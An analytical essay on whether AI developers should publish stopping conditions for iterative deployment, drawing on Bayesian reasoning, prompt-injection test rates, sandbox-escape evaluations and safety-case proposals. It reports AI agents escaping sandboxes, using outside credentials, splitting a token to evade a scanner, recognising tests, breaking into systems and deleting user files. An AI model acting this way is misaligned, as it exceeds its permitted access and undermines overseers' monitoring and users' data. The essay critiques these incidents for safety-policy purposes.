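An incident has an overall probability of 0.18 and a quiet year 0.82. The updated confidence levels for the two outcomes, weighted by those probabilities, average 0.8, the starting level. This average always equals the starting level, so if one outcome would raise a person's confidence, the other must lower it. Anyone who expects to become more confident whatever happens should already be more confident today.

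An incident takes away 36 points, while a quiet year adds only 8. With these numbers, a person who has seen one incident needs three quiet years in a row to get back above 80%.

A developer could reply that the incident raised its confidence in a different claim, that we still have a lot to learn from agents. Bayes' rule allows this, and it may well be what OpenAI meant. But the developer must still lower its confidence in the original claim, particularly if it learned so much from the incident because the damage was so great.

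A year without known incidents is also weaker evidence if incidents would have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company found its models' break-ins in a review of old test records, which it began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. The tests went back to April, so before the review Anthropic could have counted the spring as free of incidents. If a developer detects only half of all incidents, a year without a known one raises confidence from 0.80 to about 0.84, rather than to 0.88.

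### What a successful trial can rule out

Trials before a wider release raise a similar problem of scale. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: if an event never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below 3 in *n*, with 95% confidence.

If the event has probability *p* in each session, the chance of *n* sessions without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule follows because that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*.

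Suppose an agent completes 10,000 independent sessions without a serious failure. The true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the developer expands to 100 million sessions, that rate would produce 30,000 serious failures. The true number may be zero, but the trial can't rule out 30,000. To lower that upper limit to 30, the developer would need about 10 million sessions without a serious failure.

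Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that later sessions resemble earlier ones. The first customers may be unusually careful, and criminals have little reason to attack a product that hardly anyone uses.

Even a very low failure rate can produce many failures when a model is widely used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of internal use caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to access a service illegitimately. Together these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. A rate just under that ceiling would mean nearly 10,000 cases in 100 million outputs. Anthropic says that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, and most of them may have been harmless. But the number of cases rises with use even when the rate does not, so a developer that wants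 to expand needs evidence about how much harm each failure does.

### Do lessons carry over?

"Release early and learn" is too vague to test, but it depends on at least four testable claims: lessons from one model carry over to the next, fixes arrive before access widens, the developer detects failures quickly, and the worst failure stays small.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already breaks up one of the company's arguments in this way, dividing its case on catastrophic harm from misaligned models into eight numbered claims. Part of one claim rests on experience with earlier models, and the report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

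Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI worked this way, since its new systems could differ a lot from the old ones.

If lessons from early releases carry over, later models should be harder to trick with prompt injection. Readers can check this against the attack success rates that developers have published since early 2025, when OpenAI reported 23% for Operator.

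In late 2025, Anthropic tested four models in a web browser against an automated attacker that got 100 tries in each environment. Without extra safeguards, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, and the same share succeeded against its successor, Sonnet 4.5. The rate for Opus 4.5 was 8.0%. The safeguards from the first preview of Anthropic's browser agent only lowered Opus 4.5's rate to 7.6%, but an improved set brought the rates for all four models down to between 1.4% and 2.4%.

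That is good evidence that a safeguard developed through early release can protect several models at once, but not that it will hold for a much stronger model. Anthropic also cautioned that even a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

The same model looked much weaker in a different test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rival models did worse, with rates of up to 92%.

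The 2026 figures vary just as much. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a coding environment in February. When the model operated a graphical desktop, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th.

| Model | What the test counted | Model alone | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Browser: share of attacks that worked | 8.0% | 1.4% |
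| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Desktop: attacker succeeded by the 200th try | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Coding: share of tries that worked | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Coding: share of tries that worked | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Desktop: scenarios with at least one success | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

Only some of these rows are comparable. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same coding scenarios with the same attacker, and the rate fell by more than 90%. The desktop results probably show a real improvement too. The 78.6% figure equals 11 out of 14, so Anthropic may have used the same number of scenarios in February and July. If so, the number that failed dropped from 11 to one.

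The coding results show how a trend can mislead. The attack success rate was 0% for Opus 4.6, 7.03% for Opus 4.8 and 0.56% for Opus 5. The rise with Opus 4.8 may mean that the model got worse or that the attacks got better, since Anthropic's attacking tool learns from experience. VentureBeat reported a rate of about 31% for Opus 4.8 in the browser before safeguards. Two months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%, even if attackers outside the laboratory use similar methods.

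In the July card, Anthropic also said it had retired an older Gray Swan test because its models were scoring at or near the maximum. The replacement uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. The rate for OpenAI's models barely changed, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

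The improvement at Anthropic seems to have lasted into the autumn. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the small, cheap Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against attackers who adapt. Haiku 5.5 was weaker on the Gray Swan test, mostly when it operated a graphical desktop.

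The first claim holds up fairly well for a known type of failure at one company. OpenAI's flat result suggests carry-over is not automatic. The evidence is thinner for failures nobody has seen yet, since Anthropic itself warns that a model can resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

A fall in sandbox escapes is also hard to interpret. Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weak sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, also said they suspected they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model.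 Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mythos 5.2's low rate may come from better training, which would suggest that a lesson carried over, or from the model being better at recognising tests.

### Fixes, detection and the worst case

The record on fixes is mixed. Anthropic measured the weakness of its first browser safeguards and replaced them in the version it launched in late 2025, as the argument requires. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent more powers and a larger audience even though it scored below its predecessor on three of four safety tests. A developer can defend such a release by pointing to other safeguards, but not as an example of fixing problems before expanding.

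For several months of 2026, the claim about quick detection was false. Anthropic did not look for break-ins dating back to April until a rival's disclosure prompted it to, and in late May an OpenAI team noticed agents on the internet, but the company's leaders did not understand what was happening. OpenAI's monitors did much better in September, flagging an escape within 15 minutes. Some of that progress may not last, because those monitors depend partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said this may work less well as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down (BusinessToday's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

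Average results are a poor guide to the worst failure. An agent's mistakes might cost $1 per session, except in one session in 10,000, where they cost $1 million. The true average would be about $101 per session. But a trial of 1,000 sessions would have a 90% chance of including no expensive session, in which case its organisers would report an average loss of $1.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic says that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. This is reassuring about typical failures, but the worst known failures grew from a lost screen recording in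 2024 to break-ins at several organisations in 2026. Those break-ins happened during hacking tests, so they don't show that the agents on sale are equally dangerous, but they make it hard to maintain that mistakes do little harm because models are weak.

Evidence has led Anthropic to raise a published risk rating, but not to hold back its next model. Anthropic's card of 24 July put the overall risk from misalignment at "very low". Six days later the company disclosed the break-ins, and by September it was calling the risk "low", citing its August report. On 1 September it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) for the pair presents as its most capable models yet.

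### Who has to prove what?

Most of this evidence is inconclusive, so much depends on what a company does when it isn't sure. Miles Brundage made this point when he objected to OpenAI's March 2025 post. He thought the post let the company keep shipping unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". Nolan reported that Brundage called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

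Brundage, who took part in the discussions about the launch, also denied that OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 had come from expecting a sudden jump in AI. He said the company had released GPT-2 step by step and shared what it learned each time. If he is right, GPT-2 was an early case of iterative deployment, and the harmless outcome doesn't make the caution a mistake, because a person who takes precautions against a one-in-five danger will usually find that nothing happens.

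OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but its post contains a partial answer. OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and that it was open to being wrong about how progress would unfold. In August 2026 it restricted Astra when it was only possible that the model was at the Critical level, which fits those statements better than it fits Brundage's fear.

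Caution can also go wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI, has warned that people find it hard to judge when imagined risks will arrive, how widespread they will be and how severe. In the passage Willison quotes, he calls this a big problem when people use such risks to justify current policy, and adds that governments seldom give back powers. This is a serious argument against hasty laws, but it has less force against asking a company for evidence before it expands its own product, because the company can always expand later.

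*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) makes a harsher version of Brundage's objection. It is part of a series in which staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give their own views. The essay argues that a company that says its technology might cause human extinction must show that it won't. It also points out that gradual progress can be fast. OpenAI expects AI to change the world more than the centuries since 1500 have, and foreseeing that change would not make it manageable.

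One objection is that this standard may be impossible to meet. If only use can show how a stronger system behaves, nobody can prove it safe before using it, and evidence can no more count against the demand for proof than against the argument it attacks. The essay answers that scientists can test a theory on existing evidence and need not run an experiment that might kill everyone. That answer is convincing when the risk is extinction, but less convincing for an agent that books restaurants, where a failed trial ruins somebody's evening. The amount of proof required of a developer should depend on the worst thing the release could do and on whether anyone could undo it.

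In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) took a position between OpenAI's and the essay's. He agreed that releasing models in stages was helpful at the time, given proper precautions, but thought it a good policy only if a developer uses it "in part to figure out when to stop". He suspected that OpenAI released models mainly for business reasons and that the safety case happened to support the same choice.

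His deeper worry was about sudden changes. As models get stronger, he argued, safety methods may stop working just as failures become more dangerous, because the same new abilities cause both. A long run of small, instructive failures would then be very little help in predicting the next one. OpenAI answers that progress has been steady, which gives the company time to learn. The prompt-injection results partly support that answer, and the long-running model counts against it. According to BusinessToday, Altman himself now says it would be very bad if the world and the companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four.

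Mowshowitz returned to the problem in November 2026, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had judged that its new model had not reached a cyber threshold, and he asked what results would have changed the company's mind. He also noticed that Anthropic updates its safety argument by describing how each model differs from the last. He conceded that frequent releases more or less force this approach, and he agreed with most of the company's conclusions. But a company that dismisses every small change can keep using an argument long after it has stopped being credible, which is the decline that Lakatos described.

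A stopping condition is easier to test against evidence when it includes a published number. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the speed of AI progress. METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and thezvi used METR's estimate to argue that it had. A day after the release, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold on the basis of what it expects from future models. Nobody could have had the same dispute about whether the stakes are "relatively low", because that phrase gives no number to compare with METR's estimate.

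The critics have to accept unwelcome evidence too. Some of them think AI could transform or endanger the world in 2027. In *AI #194*, thezvi expects opponents to declare them discredited if it doesn't. He accepts that they should then lose some credibility, but only about as much as a forecaster who gives an outsider a real chance and then sees the favourite win. This is consistent with Bayes' rule. In the example above, someone who put the chance of high stakes at 20% should lower it to 12% after a quiet year.

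## Are there good reasons to leave the conditions unstated?

A developer may have better reasons for not publishing a number than the embarrassment of having outsiders argue with it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy in February 2026, has made the fullest case for flexibility. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives his personal views, he argues that any rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it foresaw the future well enough to choose the right commitment, but harder to do the right thing if it guessed badly.

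Karnofsky was defending flexible policies on catastrophic risk, not silence about an agent's everyday mistakes. But his reasons and those OpenAI and Anthropic have given include most of the arguments a developer could make for leaving stopping conditions out of a launch post.

### Unforeseen failures

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it does not assume theory alone can predict every problem in making AI safe, adding, "We don't even have all the questions." It built revision into its Preparedness Framework to avoid locking in outdated methods. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it wrote its first policy in 2023. Language models were then essentially chat windows, so Anthropic described the next level of safeguards in detail and deliberately left the later ones mostly blank.

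The failures of 2026 support both companies. In 2024, someone listing the ways an agent could go wrong would probably have thought of deleted files and misdirected emails, but would have been less likely to think of an agent that splits an access token in two to get it past a scanner, or of agents setting up their own message board. A developer that had promised to stop only for the listed failures could have carried on through the last two.

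But a stopping condition can name an outcome without listing its possible causes. For example, a rule that a run stops when an agent reaches a network it should not reach covers methods of escape that nobody has thought of. The developer only has to foresee the kinds of harm people care about, such as stolen money or leaked records, and that list is much shorter than a list of causes. It will still miss some things, which is a reason to revise it.

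Waiting for better knowledge also has a drawback, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early royal commission on the motor car thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

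Half of Collingridge's dilemma supports OpenAI's argument, because the commissioners could not have foreseen the real problems just by thinking harder. The other half counts against it, because a technology becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. Suppose an agent that pays invoices starts with 500 firms. In the first month, its developer can withdraw it with an apology. Two years later, 10,000 firms have laid off the clerks who used to pay the bills, and withdrawing the agent would itself do a lot of damage.

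Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily reverse, and to keep looking for signs that a decision was wrong. Iterative deployment follows that advice as long as the releases stay small. When they get large, not knowing what will go wrong is a reason to decide early how the company would withdraw them.

### Uncertain measurements

Anthropic's experience testing its models for biological risk is the best evidence that a fixed threshold can be hard to apply. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic then supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials finish.

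Karnofsky now thinks he was mistaken to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough that the evidence would persuade governments to act. He wrote that more than nine months after Anthropic had switched on its level 3 safeguards, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

This objection is serious for a rule that a company must stop once someone has shown that a model is dangerous, but weaker for a rule about what to do while nobody knows whether it is. Anthropic activated level 3 because it could not rule out the danger, and OpenAI restricted Astra for the same reason. Such a rule still needs a threshold, because somebody has to decide how much doubt is too much, but it doesn't have to wait for the science to mature.

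Agents' everyday failures are also easier to measure than a model's contribution to a biological attack. A developer can count forged invoices, for example. It would miss some cases, and it would have to decide whether the agent or the customer was at fault for an odd payment, but insurers routinely settle questions like that.

If nobody sets a limit in advance, people tend to base one on the last risk they took without harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On several early space shuttle flights, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the designers had not expected. Each time, the shuttle returned safely, and engineers examined the damage, found reasons to believe that the seals still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which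 people survive a fault so often that they stop regarding it as one. She found that managers had followed the official procedures and had not knowingly gambled with lives, but that the standard for acceptable risk had shifted a little with every flight.

On the night before Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the coldest the seals had been on any earlier flight. They suspected that cold stiffened the seals but couldn't prove it. The launch rules contained no such limit, and NASA's manager for the boosters objected to inventing one on the eve of a launch. The company withdrew its advice. A seal failed the next day, and all seven astronauts died.

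NASA would probably have fixed the seals years earlier if the evidence had been clear. When measurements are ambiguous, people can interpret each new fault in light of the last safe landing. That is a reason to write down the limit before the launch, with a margin for error, even though nobody can say exactly where it belongs. Developers whose agents have broken out several times without doing much harm run a similar risk. OpenAI called the actions that its new safeguards missed in its long-running model "low severity" without defining the term, so even its own staff might not notice if they began applying it to more serious actions.

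### Working to the test

A measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target, a problem usually called Goodhart's law. If a developer says it will hold back any agent that fails a certain test, its researchers may train the next agent to pass that test without making it much safer. Karnofsky adds that staff who have to carry out a safety measure they think is unreasonable may work hard to meet its literal requirements and forget its purpose.

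Karnofsky also describes pressure on the people who interpret the results. Under Anthropic's old policy, the company would have had to slow down or pause alone if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. GovAI also counts this incentive as one justification for the policy change, since a company that avoids declaring that a threshold has been crossed could give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

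People inside a company seldom report this kind of pressure, so Karnofsky's account deserves more weight than an outsider's suspicion. But it supports both stating the conditions and leaving them unstated. The pressure arose because Anthropic was judging its own models and stood to lose a great deal from one of the possible answers. Without a published condition, the same people still make the judgement. They can be more candid because a finding of danger no longer obliges them to act, which is the advantage Karnofsky sees in the new risk reports. The disadvantage is that a candid finding may have no consequence.

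A developer could reduce the pressure to misread test results and still keep a stated stopping condition. A company has much more reason to misread a test if the result could halt its main research for years than if it could only stop the company from signing up customers for two weeks. Smaller penalties that take effect sooner may therefore do more good than a drastic one that everybody is anxious to avoid.

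Keeping the test secret can help with the training problem, and the developer can still publish the stopping condition, as schools publish the pass mark but not the exam questions. A developer could announce that it will stop expanding if more than one attack in 100 gets through, and keep the attacks secret, which would also keep them from criminals. It could count failures among real customers too, which are harder to train for than a known test, though a company can still keep the count low by not looking very hard.

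### Needless halts and broken promises

Karnofsky's best examples of badly drawn lines come from computer security. Anthropic's level 3 standard led its staff to focus on preventing the theft of model weights, largely by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from dull repairs that would have helped against many kinds of attack. People at Anthropic also disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by skilled employees who had permission to use the weights.

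The next levels were harder still to meet, because people generally understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by slowing down almost as much. A study by the research institute RAND calls the strictest version of this standard "currently not possible". Anthropic had to choose between breaking its promise and halting for a long time, which it thought would do little good.

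GovAI considered whether Anthropic should keep its pause commitment and stop, keep the commitment but use its escape clause, or drop the commitment and explain why. GovAI preferred the third option because it thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments that a company won't follow. Its first reaction to the change had been negative, and it still expected that dropping the commitment would make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

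Anthropic also lost trust by making this choice. Zvi Mowshowitz devoted the first half of his response, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, to that loss. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Another said that people had relied on the policy when choosing careers. Karnofsky guessed that such claims were partly true, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what.

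A bad stopping condition can do harm both when a company follows it and when the company later abandons it. But a company can also come to want to abandon a good condition.

Economists call part of this problem time inconsistency, because a plan that is best today may not be the one its author will want to follow later. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a policymaker who does what is best at each moment can end up with a worse result than one who sticks to a rule. They called the first kind of policy "consistent but suboptimal".

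Suppose a government doesn't want people to build beside a river, so it announces that it will never compensate flood victims. If a flood then destroys families' homes, the decent thing to do is help them, and everyone can see this in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that the public has watched earlier governments and may not believe the promise. If people don't believe it, they build by the river anyway. The promise was useful for influencing where people built. Once the houses are there, keeping it only hurts the victims, so the government can break it without having lied or changed its values.

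A developer can get into the same position. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that business customers would pay $30 million more for an agent if they believed its developer would withdraw it after a serious failure. Suppose also that the chance of such a failure is one in five, and that withdrawal would cost $50 million. On average the promise costs $10 million and earns $30 million, so the developer should make it. But if the failure happens, the developer already has the $30 million and keeping the promise would cost it $50 million, so it would rather not. If customers work this out in advance, they won't pay the extra, and the developer loses an average gain of $20 million because it couldn't commit itself to keeping the promise.

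Reputation weakens the effect, since people are less likely to believe a developer that has already broken a promise. But it may not weaken the effect enough when a single launch is worth more to the developer than the trust it has built over years. A developer's wish to drop a condition is therefore poor evidence that the condition was bad, because the developer would want to drop a good one too.

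Sam Altman gave a small example at a Q&A with developers in January 2026. He had resolved not to give Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to his computer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*, he gave in after two hours because the agent "seems to really do reasonable things". He expected that other people were doing the same. He worried that agents are so convenient, and fail so rarely, that people will slide into trusting them even though the failures may be catastrophic.

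Altman's experience is only partly a case of time inconsistency, because he seems not to have foreseen that he would change his mind. It also resembles that of Vaughan's engineers, since he treated two hours without an accident as evidence. He made and dropped his rule alone, and it took other people to restore some of his caution. In the machine transcript of a conference a few days later, published as Sozai's *Frontier Models & AI*, he says that others persuaded him not to run Codex like that, and that he was using two laptops until he worked out what to do.

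The setting he had used did cause problems for some users. In July, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux reported a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes Sottiaux's finding that this happened most often when people had given Codex full access and turned off its sandbox. The model would try to set up a temporary folder and delete the user's home folder by mistake.

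A developer may still be right to change a condition. Kydland and Prescott's argument supports rules when people can recognise a good rule in advance, and Karnofsky complains that in AI they often can't. A company can deal with both problems by allowing only slow revisions. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's policy was already slow to change, since he began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and it took a year. But Anthropic also narrowed its level 3 security standard eight days before the company had to meet it, so some changes were evidently much easier than others.

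A company can commit to a condition and still be free to revise it, if it has to announce any change six months ahead and can't apply the change to a model it has already tested. One of Karnofsky's critics wrote that a company has not committed to a pause "if you can simply change the commitment any time", and that is right about a condition the company can change overnight.

### Stopping alone

Karnofsky's remaining reason is that a lone pause may achieve very little. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat Anthropic's pause as an opportunity. If the evidence of danger were still ambiguous, Anthropic would look alarmist, and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and hire. He also argues that whoever is winning a race can most credibly propose a draw, so a developer that drops back may lose influence over the rules for everyone.

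Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading AI company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI's halts that summer are weak evidence against this, although only the restrictions on Astra had a clear basis in OpenAI's framework.

His argument is strongest where a rival's model could endanger everybody, and much weaker where a company's own product harms its customers. If the developer withdraws the agent that pays invoices, criminals can no longer use that agent to rob 10,000 firms, whatever other companies are selling. The withdrawal would do less good if some of the firms switched to a worse agent, but that is no reason to keep selling the agent, just as a manufacturer shouldn't keep selling cars with faulty brakes because drivers might replace them with more dangerous ones.

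The prospect of stopping alone is a reason not to stop, but a developer can still state its position without promising to stop. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it made its pledge to delay depend on its competitors. GovAI adds that Anthropic could have made more unilateral commitments, such as a minimum investment in its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability.

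Karnofsky thinks that pausing unilaterally could be right in some circumstances. He has written a private document about them, which he said he might adapt for publication. He has "very low confidence" that he could describe them precisely enough to bind a company. But the document shows that someone can have definite views about when to stop and still choose not to publish them.

Discretion also lets a company show its leaders' priorities by stopping when no rule requires it to. OpenAI's September halt was probably better evidence of its leaders' priorities than compliance with a published rule would have been. But outsiders could get this evidence only after the halt, and it may not apply to future leaders.

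### Silence, secrecy and revision

The difficulty of stopping alone comes closest to justifying leaving the conditions unstated, but only in a race towards dangerous capabilities. A company in such a race may reasonably refuse to name a point at which it would stop building while its rivals continue, but it should say openly that it is refusing.

The other reasons support something weaker than leaving the conditions unstated. Unforeseen failures and badly set thresholds are reasons to let a company revise its conditions, with enough notice that it can't drop one on the day it applies. Uncertain measurements are a reason to include a margin of error. The risk that developers will train to a test is a reason to keep the test's contents secret, or at most to keep a whole condition confidential and give a copy to someone outside the company. Without that copy, nobody outside the company could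 check that the condition exists.

Most of what the launch posts left out could have been published safely. A maximum error rate for Operator, for example, would not have helped an attacker, and if OpenAI had chosen it badly, some people would probably have waited longer for software that does tasks like ordering groceries.

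## Do the developers' own proposals for capability limits fill the gap?

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed several limits on AI development, most of which would apply to every leading developer. The best reason for a company to leave its stopping conditions unstated is that it might have to stop alone, and a shared rule would remove that concern. The proposals are also more specific than the launch posts, since OpenAI chose a measure and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, specified a number of days.

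Nearly all of the developers' proposals limit how stronger models are trained, so a developer could comply and still sign up another million customers for the agent it already sells.

### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September, eight days after one of its agents reached the internet during training, OpenAI published guidelines for making such training safer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

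In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to a given context, so a good case for a model in a sealed sandbox doesn't show that the same model is safe with an email account. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to building a system as well as releasing it.

In a simple safety case for a training run, the developer might claim that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. To support this, they could argue that the model seldom tries to escape its sandbox, that the sandbox holds when it does try, and that staff would notice and stop an escape before it did damage. Each of these claims needs evidence, and if one turns out to be false, the safety case depends more on the others.

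Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers would look for training tasks that a model can win by cheating, and fix them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they would also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block a training run. They would attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model and keep records that nobody can alter. If no one answered a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

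OpenAI also specified who decides whether a training run goes ahead, and its rules are stricter than most. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that a colleague writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to reviewers who include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a new problem invalidates the case, OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing all the affected runs at once.

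The guidelines are weaker on specific numbers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's August rule gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, but the company does not appear to have published what level of test recognition would block a run. The people with vetoes also work for the company that wants to finish the run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

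Altman set a stricter standard at the UN Security Council that month, saying developers shouldn't train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems would stay under human control (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). The guidelines are narrower. They apply to reinforcement learning and don't cover the use of a finished model by staff or customers, according to The Indian Express.

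### A limit based on prediction

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure for a shared limit. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model predicts one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To find its perplexity, researchers give it text that they kept out of its training. For each token, they take the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, take the logarithm and change the sign. The average over all *N* tokens is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss:

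log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.03. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.8. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and a score of 2.8 means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among 2.8 tokens.

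Pachocki published log values measured on OpenAI's own internal code. The last two columns follow by arithmetic, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where he expects new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

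GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and the model at 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. The two differ by about ten percentage points in the last column, so small measurement errors could matter a lot for a limit.

Pachocki argues that the measure stays useful over time. Models outgrow most tests within a few years, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity since its early models. The score is also equally informative whether people or AI systems did the research behind a model. Pachocki thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could bring a surge of advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

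He therefore proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out.

Pachocki's proposal has the form of a stopping condition, including a restart criterion, which most of the earlier statements lacked. It still needs a value for the limit. Pachocki did not propose 0.68 to 0.70 as that value. Exame (2026) points out that the range is an extrapolation about where new capabilities may appear, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he gave no first limit or date.

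### What perplexity misses

Pachocki listed four weaknesses himself. One is that developers test on different text and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Models also split text into tokens differently. Longer tokens are usually harder to predict, so a model that uses them will look worse on the same text.

Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, split the same way. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that the model scored 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this a special case and suggested measuring per byte of text instead. Comparable scores therefore seem achievable, but publishing one doesn't commit a company to anything.

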